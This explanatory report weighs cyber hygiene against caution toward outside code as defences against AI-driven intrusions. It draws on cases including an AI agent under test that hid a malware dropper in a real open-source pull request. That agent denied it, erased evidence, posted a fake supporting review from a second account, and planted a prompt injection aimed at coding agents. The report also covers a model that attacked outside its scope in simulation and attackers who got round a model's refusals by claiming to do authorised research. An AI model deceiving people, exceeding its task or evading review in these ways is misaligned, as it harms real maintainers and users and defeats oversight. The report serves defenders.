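# Cyber hygiene and caution toward AI-generated code as defences against AI-driven intrusions

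## What do cyber hygiene and caution toward outside code mean here?

Cyber hygiene means the routine security practices that any organisation should maintain: installing updates, requiring strong sign-in, limiting who can access what, keeping backups and watching systems for odd behaviour. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2023* uses the term for measures such as malware protection, cloud backups, passwords, restricted administrator rights and firewalls, on the reasoning that the most common threats are relatively unsophisticated.

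Outside code is any code an organisation did not write itself. It includes changes that strangers offer to a project, published components that developers download, and code that AI tools generate. Caution toward it means deciding, before the code runs, whether to trust it.

Cyber hygiene and caution toward outside code belong together because AI systems now take part in attacks. In an AI-driven intrusion attempt, an AI model does a substantial part of the work of getting into a system, whether or not a person directed it to. The model is often an AI agent, which uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little human input. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) pairs the two defences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published it after agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026.

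### One intrusion from start to finish

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages: survey (learning about the target), delivery (getting something harmful to a weak point), breach (exploiting the weakness) and affect (doing whatever the attack was for). Its advice on particular products is dated, but the stages still describe what any attacker has to do. One of its case studies, about a system administrator at a high-profile British organisation, shows where a defender can intervene.

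The attackers first identified the administrator and their interests, probably from public sources. They then sent an email tailored to those interests to the administrator's personal address. This is social engineering, which means deceiving a person into granting access, running a file or approving something harmful. An organisation can make the first stage harder by publishing less about its staff and systems and training people to distrust unexpected attachments. The NCSC recommends training but warns against depending on it, because busy people handle too many messages to catch every bad one.

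The attackers got in when the administrator read the email on the same computer they used for administration and downloaded a document from a file-sharing site. The document repeatedly showed a prompt for permission to run a program until the administrator clicked "OK". The malicious payload (the harmful code that an attack delivers) then installed itself disguised as a legitimate file. In the NCSC's view, a web filter or malware scanner, which the computer lacked, should have blocked the download, and a rule allowing only approved programs to run would have stopped the payload even after the click. In the paper's other two case studies, the attackers used known flaws in visitors' software and didn't need anyone to click on a prompt. Up-to-date patches would have prevented this.

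Once inside, the payload had the administrator's access. After some days it fetched a second program that gave the attackers remote control, and for nearly a week they collected screenshots showing details of the network and of several business-critical systems. The most important control at this point is least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. If the administrator had read email from an ordinary account on an ordinary machine, the payload would have started with far less access. This intrusion stayed on one computer, but at another company in the same paper the malware reached more than 300. The attackers there were already mapping the network and picking out valuable users when security monitoring detected them.

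Monitoring also stopped the attack in the administrator's case. Staff noticed data leaving, blocked the attackers' internet domains and disconnected the machine before the attack did significant damage, though the clean-up still required outside specialists. An unnoticed attacker can go on to steal data, redirect payments or encrypt files and demand a ransom. At that stage, a rehearsed response plan helps staff contain the attack, and backups reduce the loss if the attacker cannot reach them.

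The NCSC chose these cases, and its statements about what "would have" stopped each attack are expert judgements made afterwards, not tests. They still show why defenders layer their controls, since every control fails sometimes and one working control at any stage can break the sequence. According to the paper, basic controls should defeat most attacks that use off-the-shelf tools, but an organisation has to assume that an attacker with custom tools will get in. Such tools may exploit a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists when attackers first use it. Against those attackers, organisations have to rely more on monitoring and recovery.

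### Who, or what, is attacking

AI can enter this sequence in three ways, the simplest being a person using AI as a tool. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, by the security company Sophos, classifies AI threats partly by how much of the work the model does. At the low end, someone has a model write a script, a fake website or a deceptive email, then deploys it themselves. Sophos gives the example of an attacker who targeted several Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, using OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude Code to write scripts and tools. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software for a developer.

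A person can also choose a target and leave most of the attack to an agent. The fullest example Sophos cites is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly thirty government and critical-infrastructure targets, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The agent looked for exposed services, broke into a web server, collected credentials and moved through the victim's cloud systems, while people supplied the strategy. Sophos considers such attacks still rare, but the category has blurry boundaries, and Sophos places parts of the Mexican campaign within it.

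An AI agent can also break into other people's systems without anyone intending an attack, if it exceeds its instructions while pursuing a difficult task. Sophos' scheme has no category for this because each of its attacks involves a malicious person. AISI treats it as a distinct source of harm, but cautions that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

A defender often cannot tell which of these is at work, because emails, sign-in attempts, web requests and proposed code changes carry no reliable label. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes research by the security company Socket on an agent that contributed code to open-source projects and then emailed the people running them to sell consulting services. Its emails passed the standard checks on a sender's domain, and neither its GitHub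 account nor its website disclosed that it was an AI, though it did tell one Socket engineer. The agent was looking for customers, but an attacker could present itself in the same way.

Defenders mostly don't need to know whether an intruder is a criminal, a spy or a wayward AI agent. Patching a flaw closes it to all three, and an account with little access is of little use to any of them. Sophos says existing protections still apply to AI-written malware and lures, because what matters is what gets delivered. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the steps the UK government recommends to businesses against AI-driven attacks are the ones it already recommends against traditional attacks.

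There are exceptions. Sophos expects more campaigns, more variants and quicker adaptation, which would strain any control that depends on a person acting. Some malware also becomes harder to recognise. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28, got its commands from a hosted language model while it ran. The commands differed between victims' systems, so examining the file in advance revealed less, and traffic to AI services became one of the few dependable signs. Who is behind an intrusion also matters after an incident, because the operator of an agent that has overstepped will probably want to stop it once told, while a criminal will not. The NCSC's assessment of AI's effect on cyber intrusion up to 2027 also warns that "technical surprise is likely", so the present overlap between old and new attacks may not last.

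### Why outside code needs its own caution

Outside code often enters an open-source project through a pull request, which is a proposed change. A maintainer decides whether to accept it, much as the owner of a shared document decides whether to accept edits suggested by anyone with the link.

Code also arrives as packages, which are published pieces of reusable software. A package that other software relies on is called a dependency, and one compromised dependency can affect all the software that uses it. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through software or a supplier they already trust. Coding agents make this route faster. Sophos points out that an agent can fetch a compromised package during its normal work, without a human reading what changed.

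There are two reasons to be careful with AI-generated code. A person or an agent may have written it to do harm, or it may contain unintended flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes the second problem with an invented example. A developer adds a feature that stores user input in a database. The feature works, but it doesn't properly check the input first, so an attacker could later insert malicious data. In the example, an AI reviewer catches the mistake, but an AI could just as well have written the code. The example does not show how often AI-written code contains such flaws.

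The two problems call for different checks. It helps against malice to know who sent the code and to run it first in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach other systems. A sandbox may expose a program that tries to steal passwords, but it will probably not expose the missing input check, because a program with this flaw still does what its author intended. Finding the flaw takes a careful reading or security tests, and trustworthy authors can make this mistake too. A reviewer cannot always tell the two problems apart, since a malicious author can disguise a deliberate flaw as an honest mistake.

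Text can also be dangerous when an AI system reads it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The system may obey the line instead of treating it as part of the document. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* attributes this weakness to the technology's lack of a built-in division between instructions and data.

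### Two official lists of basics

Cyber Essentials, which began in June 2014, is the UK government's certification scheme for basic security. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent technical audit, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. In the year to March 2025, organisations obtained 37,298 certificates at the basic level and 11,950 at the higher one. The current rules, in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), set out five technical controls.

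The second list is newer and is written for executives. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, issued a joint warning about AI. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) contains five practical actions. The agencies say these actions are "not new, but are now urgent". The table lists each control beside the most similar action.

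| Cyber Essentials control | Main requirements | Nearest Five Eyes action |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block unauthenticated incoming connections by default; keep firewall administration pages off the internet unless there is a documented need and added protection | Reduce your attack surface |
| Secure configuration | Remove unneeded accounts and software; change default passwords; turn off features that run files automatically | Reduce your attack surface |
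| Security update management | Install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of release; remove unsupported software or cut it off from the internet | Accelerate patching processes; address legacy systems |
| User access control | Give people only the access their role needs; use separate accounts for administration; require multi-factor authentication for cloud services | Review and strengthen identity and access controls |
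| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software, or allow only approved and signed applications | None |
| None (backups recommended, not required) | None | Prepare for incidents before they happen |

An attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to exploit. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The NCSC accepts codes sent by text message but advises organisations to choose something better where they can. It also accepts passkeys, which are phishing-resistant, meaning that a fake website cannot capture and reuse the login.

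Four of the five actions have a close counterpart in Cyber Essentials. But the Five Eyes agencies have no separate action on malware, and Cyber Essentials does not require an organisation to rehearse an incident or even to keep backups, so it does little to address the last stage of an intrusion. The NCSC chose its 14-day limit for patching as a compromise, because a longer limit would be a serious risk and a shorter one might not be practical. The Five Eyes agencies ask for faster patching because, they say, AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but they do not specify a number of days.

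The overlap between the lists is weaker support for the basics than it looks, because the lists are not independent opinions. The NCSC sets the Cyber Essentials requirements, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, was one of the six signatories of the joint statement. The statement also gives no data for its claims about the pace of AI.

Both largely omit checks on outside code. Cyber Essentials counts scripts and libraries as software, so its update rule applies to them, and its malware control can block unapproved applications. But it does not require organisations to review pull requests or vet new packages, so a certified organisation could still merge a stranger's code without reading it. It also excludes the custom-built parts of web applications, referring organisations to a separate code of practice for software security.

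## What stopped an AI agent from planting malware in a real project?

In late July 2026, an AI agent offered malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source network scanner. A student spotted the code and warned the project, and the maintainer rejected the code. The agent was taking part in a security test at AISI, which had never given it myNetwork as a target. AISI has since published a summary and a longer technical report. It had transcripts of the agent's runs, so it could compare what the agent attempted with what people on the receiving end saw, which investigators of ordinary intrusions can rarely do.

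### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing how far an attacker can get. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI (2026), each agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a piece of protected data that proves the agent got in. The instructions listed the networks the agent could attack and named several systems as off limits.

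AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran in sandboxes that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. They could still reach outsiders from inside the sandboxes because they had internet access.

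In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found agents acting on the live internet in ways it had not authorised. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol took both of its actions in a single run. It reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though the server never worked as intended.

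The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the models by their counts, nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 and one out of 35 for Sol, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. The 19 actions weren't independent, since most belonged to one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

### A bug fix with malware inside

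The agent chose the project by mistake while searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise. The name of one code repository matched a keyword from the range's theme, and a developer's email domain matched one the agent had found in its test environment. Neither had any connection to AISI. The agent planned to plant malware in the software, wait for an automatic update to carry it onto a machine inside the range, and take over that machine. The plan could not have solved the task, but it could have infected real people's computers. A project can therefore become a target by coincidence, so its maintainer can't rely on nobody having a reason to attack it.

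The agent opened a pull request titled "Fix crash by adding fallback" on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts myNetwork. The Hacker News reports that it contained a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, a program that brings other malware onto a computer. Checking that the crash was fixed would not have revealed the dropper. The project's automated checks might have missed it too, because the agent had written it to stay inactive while they ran. The best evidence was in the changed lines, which included code that a crash fix did not need.

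An ordinary access limit gave people a chance to inspect the agent's change before it took effect. The agent could propose a change to myNetwork but could not merge it (make it part of the project), so it had to persuade someone who could. If the maintainer had merged the change, the malware would have compromised anyone developing the program from that repository. It would also have gone into the project's installers and reached anyone who later downloaded them.

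### The student and the two accounts

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request by chance. More than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, and he was looking for projects to work on to improve his CV. He posted a warning on the project's page that the change hid a malware dropper. His account comes from a Reuters interview in Carrier Management (2026). Reuters checked it against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

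The agent denied everything, then rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence. During the dispute it used three versions of the malicious payload, replacing each one after somebody caught it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent also claimed the suspicious code was left over by accident from private testing. A careful reader of the thread could have noticed that this contradicted the earlier denial and that the code kept changing.

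The agent soon joined in from a second account, posing as a German engineer called Lena Brandt who used the software. "Brandt" said she had reviewed the code and found no malware. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning in the technical report, the agent planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look independent. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

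The maintainer and Demir could not see that reasoning. They saw an unfamiliar account join the dispute to support another unfamiliar account, and both pressed for the change to be accepted. Neither account had earned any trust on the project, so their agreement was worth very little. But Demir, who had not known he was arguing with an AI, told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

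He settled the question by running the code in a sandbox and assessing it again with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Both checks supported his original judgement. Reports differ on the order of events. SC Media puts the sandbox test after the two accounts had made him doubt himself, while Socket's *UK Cyber Test* puts it before his public warning and says he had first spotted malicious instructions in a related bug report.

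The sandbox, a common type called a Docker container, was essential. The agent could briefly run commands inside the container while the test ran, but it did not get out or obtain any credentials. On Demir's ordinary system, the same test could have exposed his files and saved passwords. If the container had had no network connection, the agent would not have had even that brief access.

It is hard to say how much Claude contributed, because Demir already suspected the code and had evidence besides the chatbot's answer. A project that relied on an AI reviewer alone would have been more vulnerable, because the agent was also planting instructions meant for AI tools.

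The maintainer eventually agreed with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, but Reuters reports that Demir raised the alarm first. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether the project would have rejected the code without Demir's warning. If the maintainer had trusted the two accounts instead of Demir, no other known safeguard would have kept the malware from the project's users.

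### Emails and hidden instructions

While this argument went on, the agent tried to get around the review by sending messages and files to two developers under invented identities. Socket counts five file transfers, two carrying malicious payloads and three meant to persuade the maintainer to merge and release the change. SC Media reports that the malicious files were meant to steal GitHub credentials, which would have let the agent merge the code itself, however careful the reviewer was.

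A recipient could have noticed that an unknown sender was pressing them to accept a file and make a decision at the same time. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it could not establish whether anyone opened the messages, so there is no basis for crediting any safeguard with stopping them. The messages may have failed because the developers were cautious or because they never looked at them.

The agent also wrote a prompt injection into a bug report on another project, myPhotos, about an app that crashed on startup. A hidden comment, which addressed Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by name, instructed coding agents to reproduce the problem by running a malicious setup script. A person reading the page would not have seen the comment, but software that fetched the underlying text would have received it. If a developer's coding agent had obeyed it, the script would have run with that agent's access.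 Demir found this too, while he was investigating the pull request. The Mythos 5 agent also left a fake automated message for the next AI agent, stating that the pull request was approved and waiting for someone to merge it, although the pull request itself showed no such approval.

### The alert at AISI

AISI discovered this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The unusual route was enough to trigger an alert, without anyone having to understand what the agent was doing. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. They stopped the related evaluations and suspended the organisation's access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Anthropic models. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated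 the machines.

AISI's one-hour response time counts from when it learned of the activity. The unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, and the agent behind the pull request had been working on its scheme for about 34 hours. AISI accepts that live monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner.

The attempts might well have continued without the alert. After Demir challenged it, the agent considered adopting a new identity and carrying on. Agents had also left accounts and instructions in public places, where agents in later runs found and used them. GitHub suspended one account after the agent created malicious repositories with it, and the agent appealed. Blocking individual accounts could slow this activity, but only AISI's shutdown ended it.

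AISI's own access controls were the weak point. It had chosen to allow open internet access at a time when models were less capable, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Similar controls here would have limited the agents to the downloads their task required, and would probably have prevented the pull request and the emails. AISI is now adding such controls to its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations.

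### Faulty prompts and a real person

AISI's test made this behaviour more likely in several ways. Some agents on the newer, harder range received the prompt for the older one, so they wrongly concluded that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions. AISI's instructions also did not say how the agents could use the internet, or that they must not deceive people. The wrong prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, though, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

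It was unclear at first whether the agent understood that it was attacking real people. At one point it reasoned that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", yet it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic returned to the question in analyses published on 23 October. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI told it outright that its target was a real person unrelated to the test, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. It often acknowledged that an attack would do harm and then went ahead. In many cases it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, which made continuing seem acceptable.

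Anthropic replayed the July transcript from a chosen point to see what Mythos 5 and three other models would do next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for the others. This difference suggests that the model, and not just the set-up, contributed a good deal to the outcome. Each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% isn't the chance that a fresh Mythos 5 agent would attack somebody.

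Maintainers therefore cannot count on an agent stopping because someone tells it that real people will get hurt. The findings also matter to whoever runs the agent, because AISI warns that mistaken reasoning of this kind can make a harmful action look benign to a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carry out an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published one. Most of what is known about the agent's side of the incident therefore comes from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model, although both have published findings that embarrass them.

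### How narrow the margin was

AISI concludes from the incident that standard cyber hygiene, together with caution in verifying outside code, remains the most effective response. It also concludes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

These are compatible, since the best available defence can still be unreliable. But the incident is much better evidence for caution toward outside code than for cyber hygiene in general. Demir read the changes, tested them in isolation and stood by his findings, and the maintainer refused them. Limited access also helped, because the agent had to ask for approval. Patching and backups played no known part in protecting myNetwork, so this case didn't test them.

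The second conclusion seems right, because so much depended on chance. Demir came across the project because he needed something for his CV. He knew enough to recognise a dropper, and he was willing to keep accusing a stranger in public after an apparently independent reviewer had contradicted him. Many projects will have no one like him looking when an attack comes. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher who spoke to Reuters, thinks autonomous agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attempts. An agent can also keep arguing for as long as its operator lets it run. A single failed attack can't show how often maintainers would catch later ones.

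### The same kind of attack in simulation

In September 2026, AISI published test results that bear on how well human review might hold up. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulation that could not touch live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

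The attack resembled the one in July but was carried out more patiently. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says it began after AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. Astra picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. It submitted harmless contributions to build trust and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. This fooled the simulated reviewer, who approved the code. The fake accounts also disputed accurate security reviews, much as "Lena Brandt" had argued against Demir.

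The safeguard that held in July failed in the simulation. It is uncertain how far this result applies to real projects, because a simulated reviewer may be easier to fool than a maintainer who knows the code and its contributors. The simulation at least shows that an agent can manufacture a record of useful contributions, which Mythos 5's fake accounts did not do.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Gooding, draws on OpenAI's documentation to show that clear instructions from the operator made a large difference in an earlier set of AISI tests. When the instructions did not specify whether the agent could use the internet, Astra pursued attacks on simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When they explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. The 12% and the later 29.2% come from different tests, so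 they do not show a rise. In the later tests, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had rewritten the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. A prohibition is easy to write and worth having, but it protects a maintainer only if the stranger running the agent has included one. Gooding points out that the maintainer will probably not see the agent's task or its reasoning.

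Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a safeguard only if a person answers, or if the system blocks the action until someone does.

AISI considers the main weakness of these results to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. If it attacked only because it thought the targets were fictional, the figures are weaker evidence of how it would treat real projects. AISI cautions, however, that other models have wrongly declared real environments to be simulated before taking unauthorised action, as Mythos 5 did in July. It concludes that Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation.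 OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, and AISI says that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, though both could become less dependable as models improve.

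## How have AI-driven intrusions got into organisations so far?

Among the best-documented break-ins by people using AI, those that investigators could trace usually began at a login page or server that anyone on the internet could reach, with a weak password or a software flaw. The attackers in the best-documented cases did not need to persuade anyone at the victim organisation, unlike the Mythos 5 agent that attacked myNetwork, which had to persuade a maintainer to accept its code.

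### Weak passwords on exposed firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one criminal or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between a network and the internet, so whoever administers it is in a powerful position. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, investigated the campaign and saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves (*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, 2026).

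The attacker's software searched the internet for the pages that staff use to administer these firewalls, then tried commonly reused passwords. A correct guess was enough to get in because the accounts did not require multi-factor authentication. Requiring it would probably have stopped the attacker at this point, and so would keeping the administration pages off the internet, as Cyber Essentials normally requires.

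One guessed password then exposed many others. A FortiGate firewall's settings file contains recoverable passwords for staff who connect remotely, along with details of the internal network. The attacker used these passwords to log in through the victim's VPN, the encrypted connection for remote staff. At several organisations they then took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts across a network, and copied all its stored credentials. In at least one case, the most powerful account had either a weak password or one that also appeared in the firewall's settings.

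The attacker also targeted backup servers. These often hold powerful credentials, and an attacker who controls them can destroy a victim's backups before encrypting its files. AWS therefore considers the campaign consistent with preparation for ransomware, though it does not report that the attacker deployed any. AWS recommends keeping backup copies that even an administrator cannot alter.

Where defences were better, the attacker mostly failed. Their notes listed patched services, closed connections, and known flaws that did not apply to the victim's version of the software. The attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". When an AI-written plan stopped matching what they found, the attacker could not adapt and usually moved on to an easier target.

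This is unusually direct evidence for basic controls, because it comes from the attacker's record of what got in the way. However, AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium, and a more capable attacker might have got round the same obstacles. An organisation that deters an attacker like this one may also just divert them to another organisation, so the overall benefit is smaller than the benefit to each well-defended organisation.

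AI mainly let one unskilled attacker do a great deal of work. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts, draw up attack plans and organise what they had stolen. Once, they gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach the systems they could not get into. AWS thinks a campaign on this scale would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The figure of 600 counts devices, though, and some of them belonged to the same organisation or to a company that manages networks for others.

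### Flaws in servers that face the internet

The Chinese state-sponsored group behind GTG-1002 had better resources and chose its targets, which included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The primary account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), confirms successful intrusions at only a handful of the roughly 30 organisations targeted.

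In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Code found a server-side request forgery flaw in a target's systems. Such a flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests, including to internal systems the outsider cannot reach directly. Claude Code wrote code to exploit the flaw and checked that it worked before a person approved the break-in. Claude Code's work took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

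Once inside, the agent depended on credentials, which it extracted from configuration files and internal services before testing where else they worked. In another of Anthropic's examples, it logged into a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and created a new account so the attackers could return. Defenders may still be able to interrupt this after missing the original flaw. Least privilege limits what attackers can reach with stolen credentials, and monitoring can detect a new account that nobody requested.

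Anthropic gives too little detail to identify with confidence which security control the victims lacked. It does not name the victims or say whether patches existed for the flaws, and it says little about the victims' defences. It also does not explain why the attackers failed at most of their targets. Good security may have stopped some of the attacks, but so may Anthropic, which banned the attackers' accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation.

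The agent's errors also hindered the attackers. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Organisations cannot rely on such errors to protect them as models become more reliable.

The attacks on Mexican government bodies also relied partly on exposed servers. Gambit Security, which recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, published its findings in April 2026. According to SOCRadar's summary, the attacker got into Mexico's tax authority by running code on a public-facing server. A log shows that Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes, while a person would normally have spent much longer on trial and error.

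The extent of the damage is disputed. According to SC Media, Gambit found that the attacker used 20 flaws identified by Claude and stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter lists and civil registry files. The tax authority and the national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. An attacker's own files are imperfect proof of what they took, particularly if an AI model wrote some of them, because Claude often exaggerated its success during GTG-1002. But institutions that had lost this much data would also have an obvious reason to deny it.

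Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attacker compromised several of the Mexican victims manually, so not every breach in the campaign should be counted as a success for AI.

In both campaigns the attackers deceived the AI model instead of the victim's staff. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, while the attacker in Mexico first posed as a bug hunter. Claude objected when asked to delete logs and command history, but the attacker got round this by claiming to be doing authorised research. A developer's safeguards can delay an attack or expose the person behind it, as they eventually did with GTG-1002, but potential victims cannot check whether those safeguards will work.

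### The attempt on a water utility's controls

One Mexican victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The industrial-security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion for its *AI in the Breach* (2026). It confirmed a serious compromise of the utility's office network that began in January 2026. Its account starts after the attacker was inside, so it does not establish how they got in.

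The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. They asked Claude to explore the office network, and it found a server that connected the office systems to those that monitor and control water infrastructure. Claude identified the server as important without being told. A single password protected the login page, so Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of default passwords and others based on information about the utility. It then tried them automatically in large numbers.

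None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Dragos does not say why the passwords failed. The simplest explanation is that the utility had changed the default password to one that was not on the list, though a limit on repeated attempts would have had the same effect. Either way, it was a narrow escape. A second authentication factor would have made a correct guess much less useful, and tighter separation between the networks could have kept the attacker from reaching the login page at all.

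The speed of Claude's work matters more here than its originality. Claude identified the industrial server within hours of gaining access to the office network, which Dragos says usually takes considerably longer by hand. It also used publicly known techniques to write a 17,000-line program for use inside the network, and kept revising it when something failed. A separate tool for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a dependable one within two days.

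Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective for industrial systems, and that operators also need to monitor activity inside their networks and respond to it. Dragos specialises in this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but the case supports it. The outer defences had already failed, and only a single password protected a server connected to a city's water controls. If that password had been on the list the attacker tried, only somebody noticing the intrusion could have limited the harm.

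### Agents that exceeded their task

Some recent intrusions had no criminal or spy behind them. In July 2026, AI agents that had gone beyond their task breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three more organisations. One of the incidents it disclosed involved a malicious package that ran on 15 systems.

A package gets past defences that would have stopped the firewall attacker. Nobody has to guess a password or connect from outside, because the victim's own system fetches and runs the package, so blocking incoming connections doesn't help. None of the 15 systems had checks that prevented the package from running, so the useful controls are those that apply before installation or limit what the code can do afterwards.

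The table compares the cases for which the attacker's route is at least partly known.

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Missing or weak control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January to February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminal or small group | Commonly reused passwords on exposed administration pages | Multi-factor authentication; keeping administration pages off the internet |
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Flaws in exposed services, followed by use of stolen credentials | Not established |
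| Mexican tax authority, December 2025 to February 2026 (breach disputed) | Unknown | Code run on a public-facing server | Not established |
| Monterrey water utility, from January 2026 | Same unknown attacker | First entry unclear; later attempt to guess the password of an industrial server failed | Second factor on the industrial server; stronger separation from the office network |
| Package disclosed by Anthropic, July 2026 | AI agent exceeding its task | Malicious package that ran on 15 systems | An effective check before the package ran |

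The public evidence clearly shows what was missing at the point of entry only for the firewall campaign, so it does not support claims that basic hygiene would have prevented all these intrusions. For example, patching would have kept out the GTG-1002 attackers only if fixes were available for the flaws they used.

### How ordinary incidents begin

A handful of investigations cannot show what is typical. The NCSC's annual review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, gives a wider picture, although it covers all serious incidents and not just those involving AI. The review, published on 3 November 2026, covers the year to 31 August. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026), the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 (about 18%) needed its support. The agency classed 80 of these as nationally significant.

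Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

- exploitation of an application that faces the public
- phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening something harmful
- misuse of a valid account
- exploitation of a remote service, such as one that staff use to connect from home

Most of these routes appear in the AI cases. GTG-1002 exploited exposed services and then misused valid accounts, and the firewall attacker logged in remotely with other people's passwords. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), even state-linked intrusions often exploited flaws for which the victim had not applied an available patch in time. An organisation that has closed these four routes has therefore dealt with the way most serious incidents start, whether or not AI is involved.

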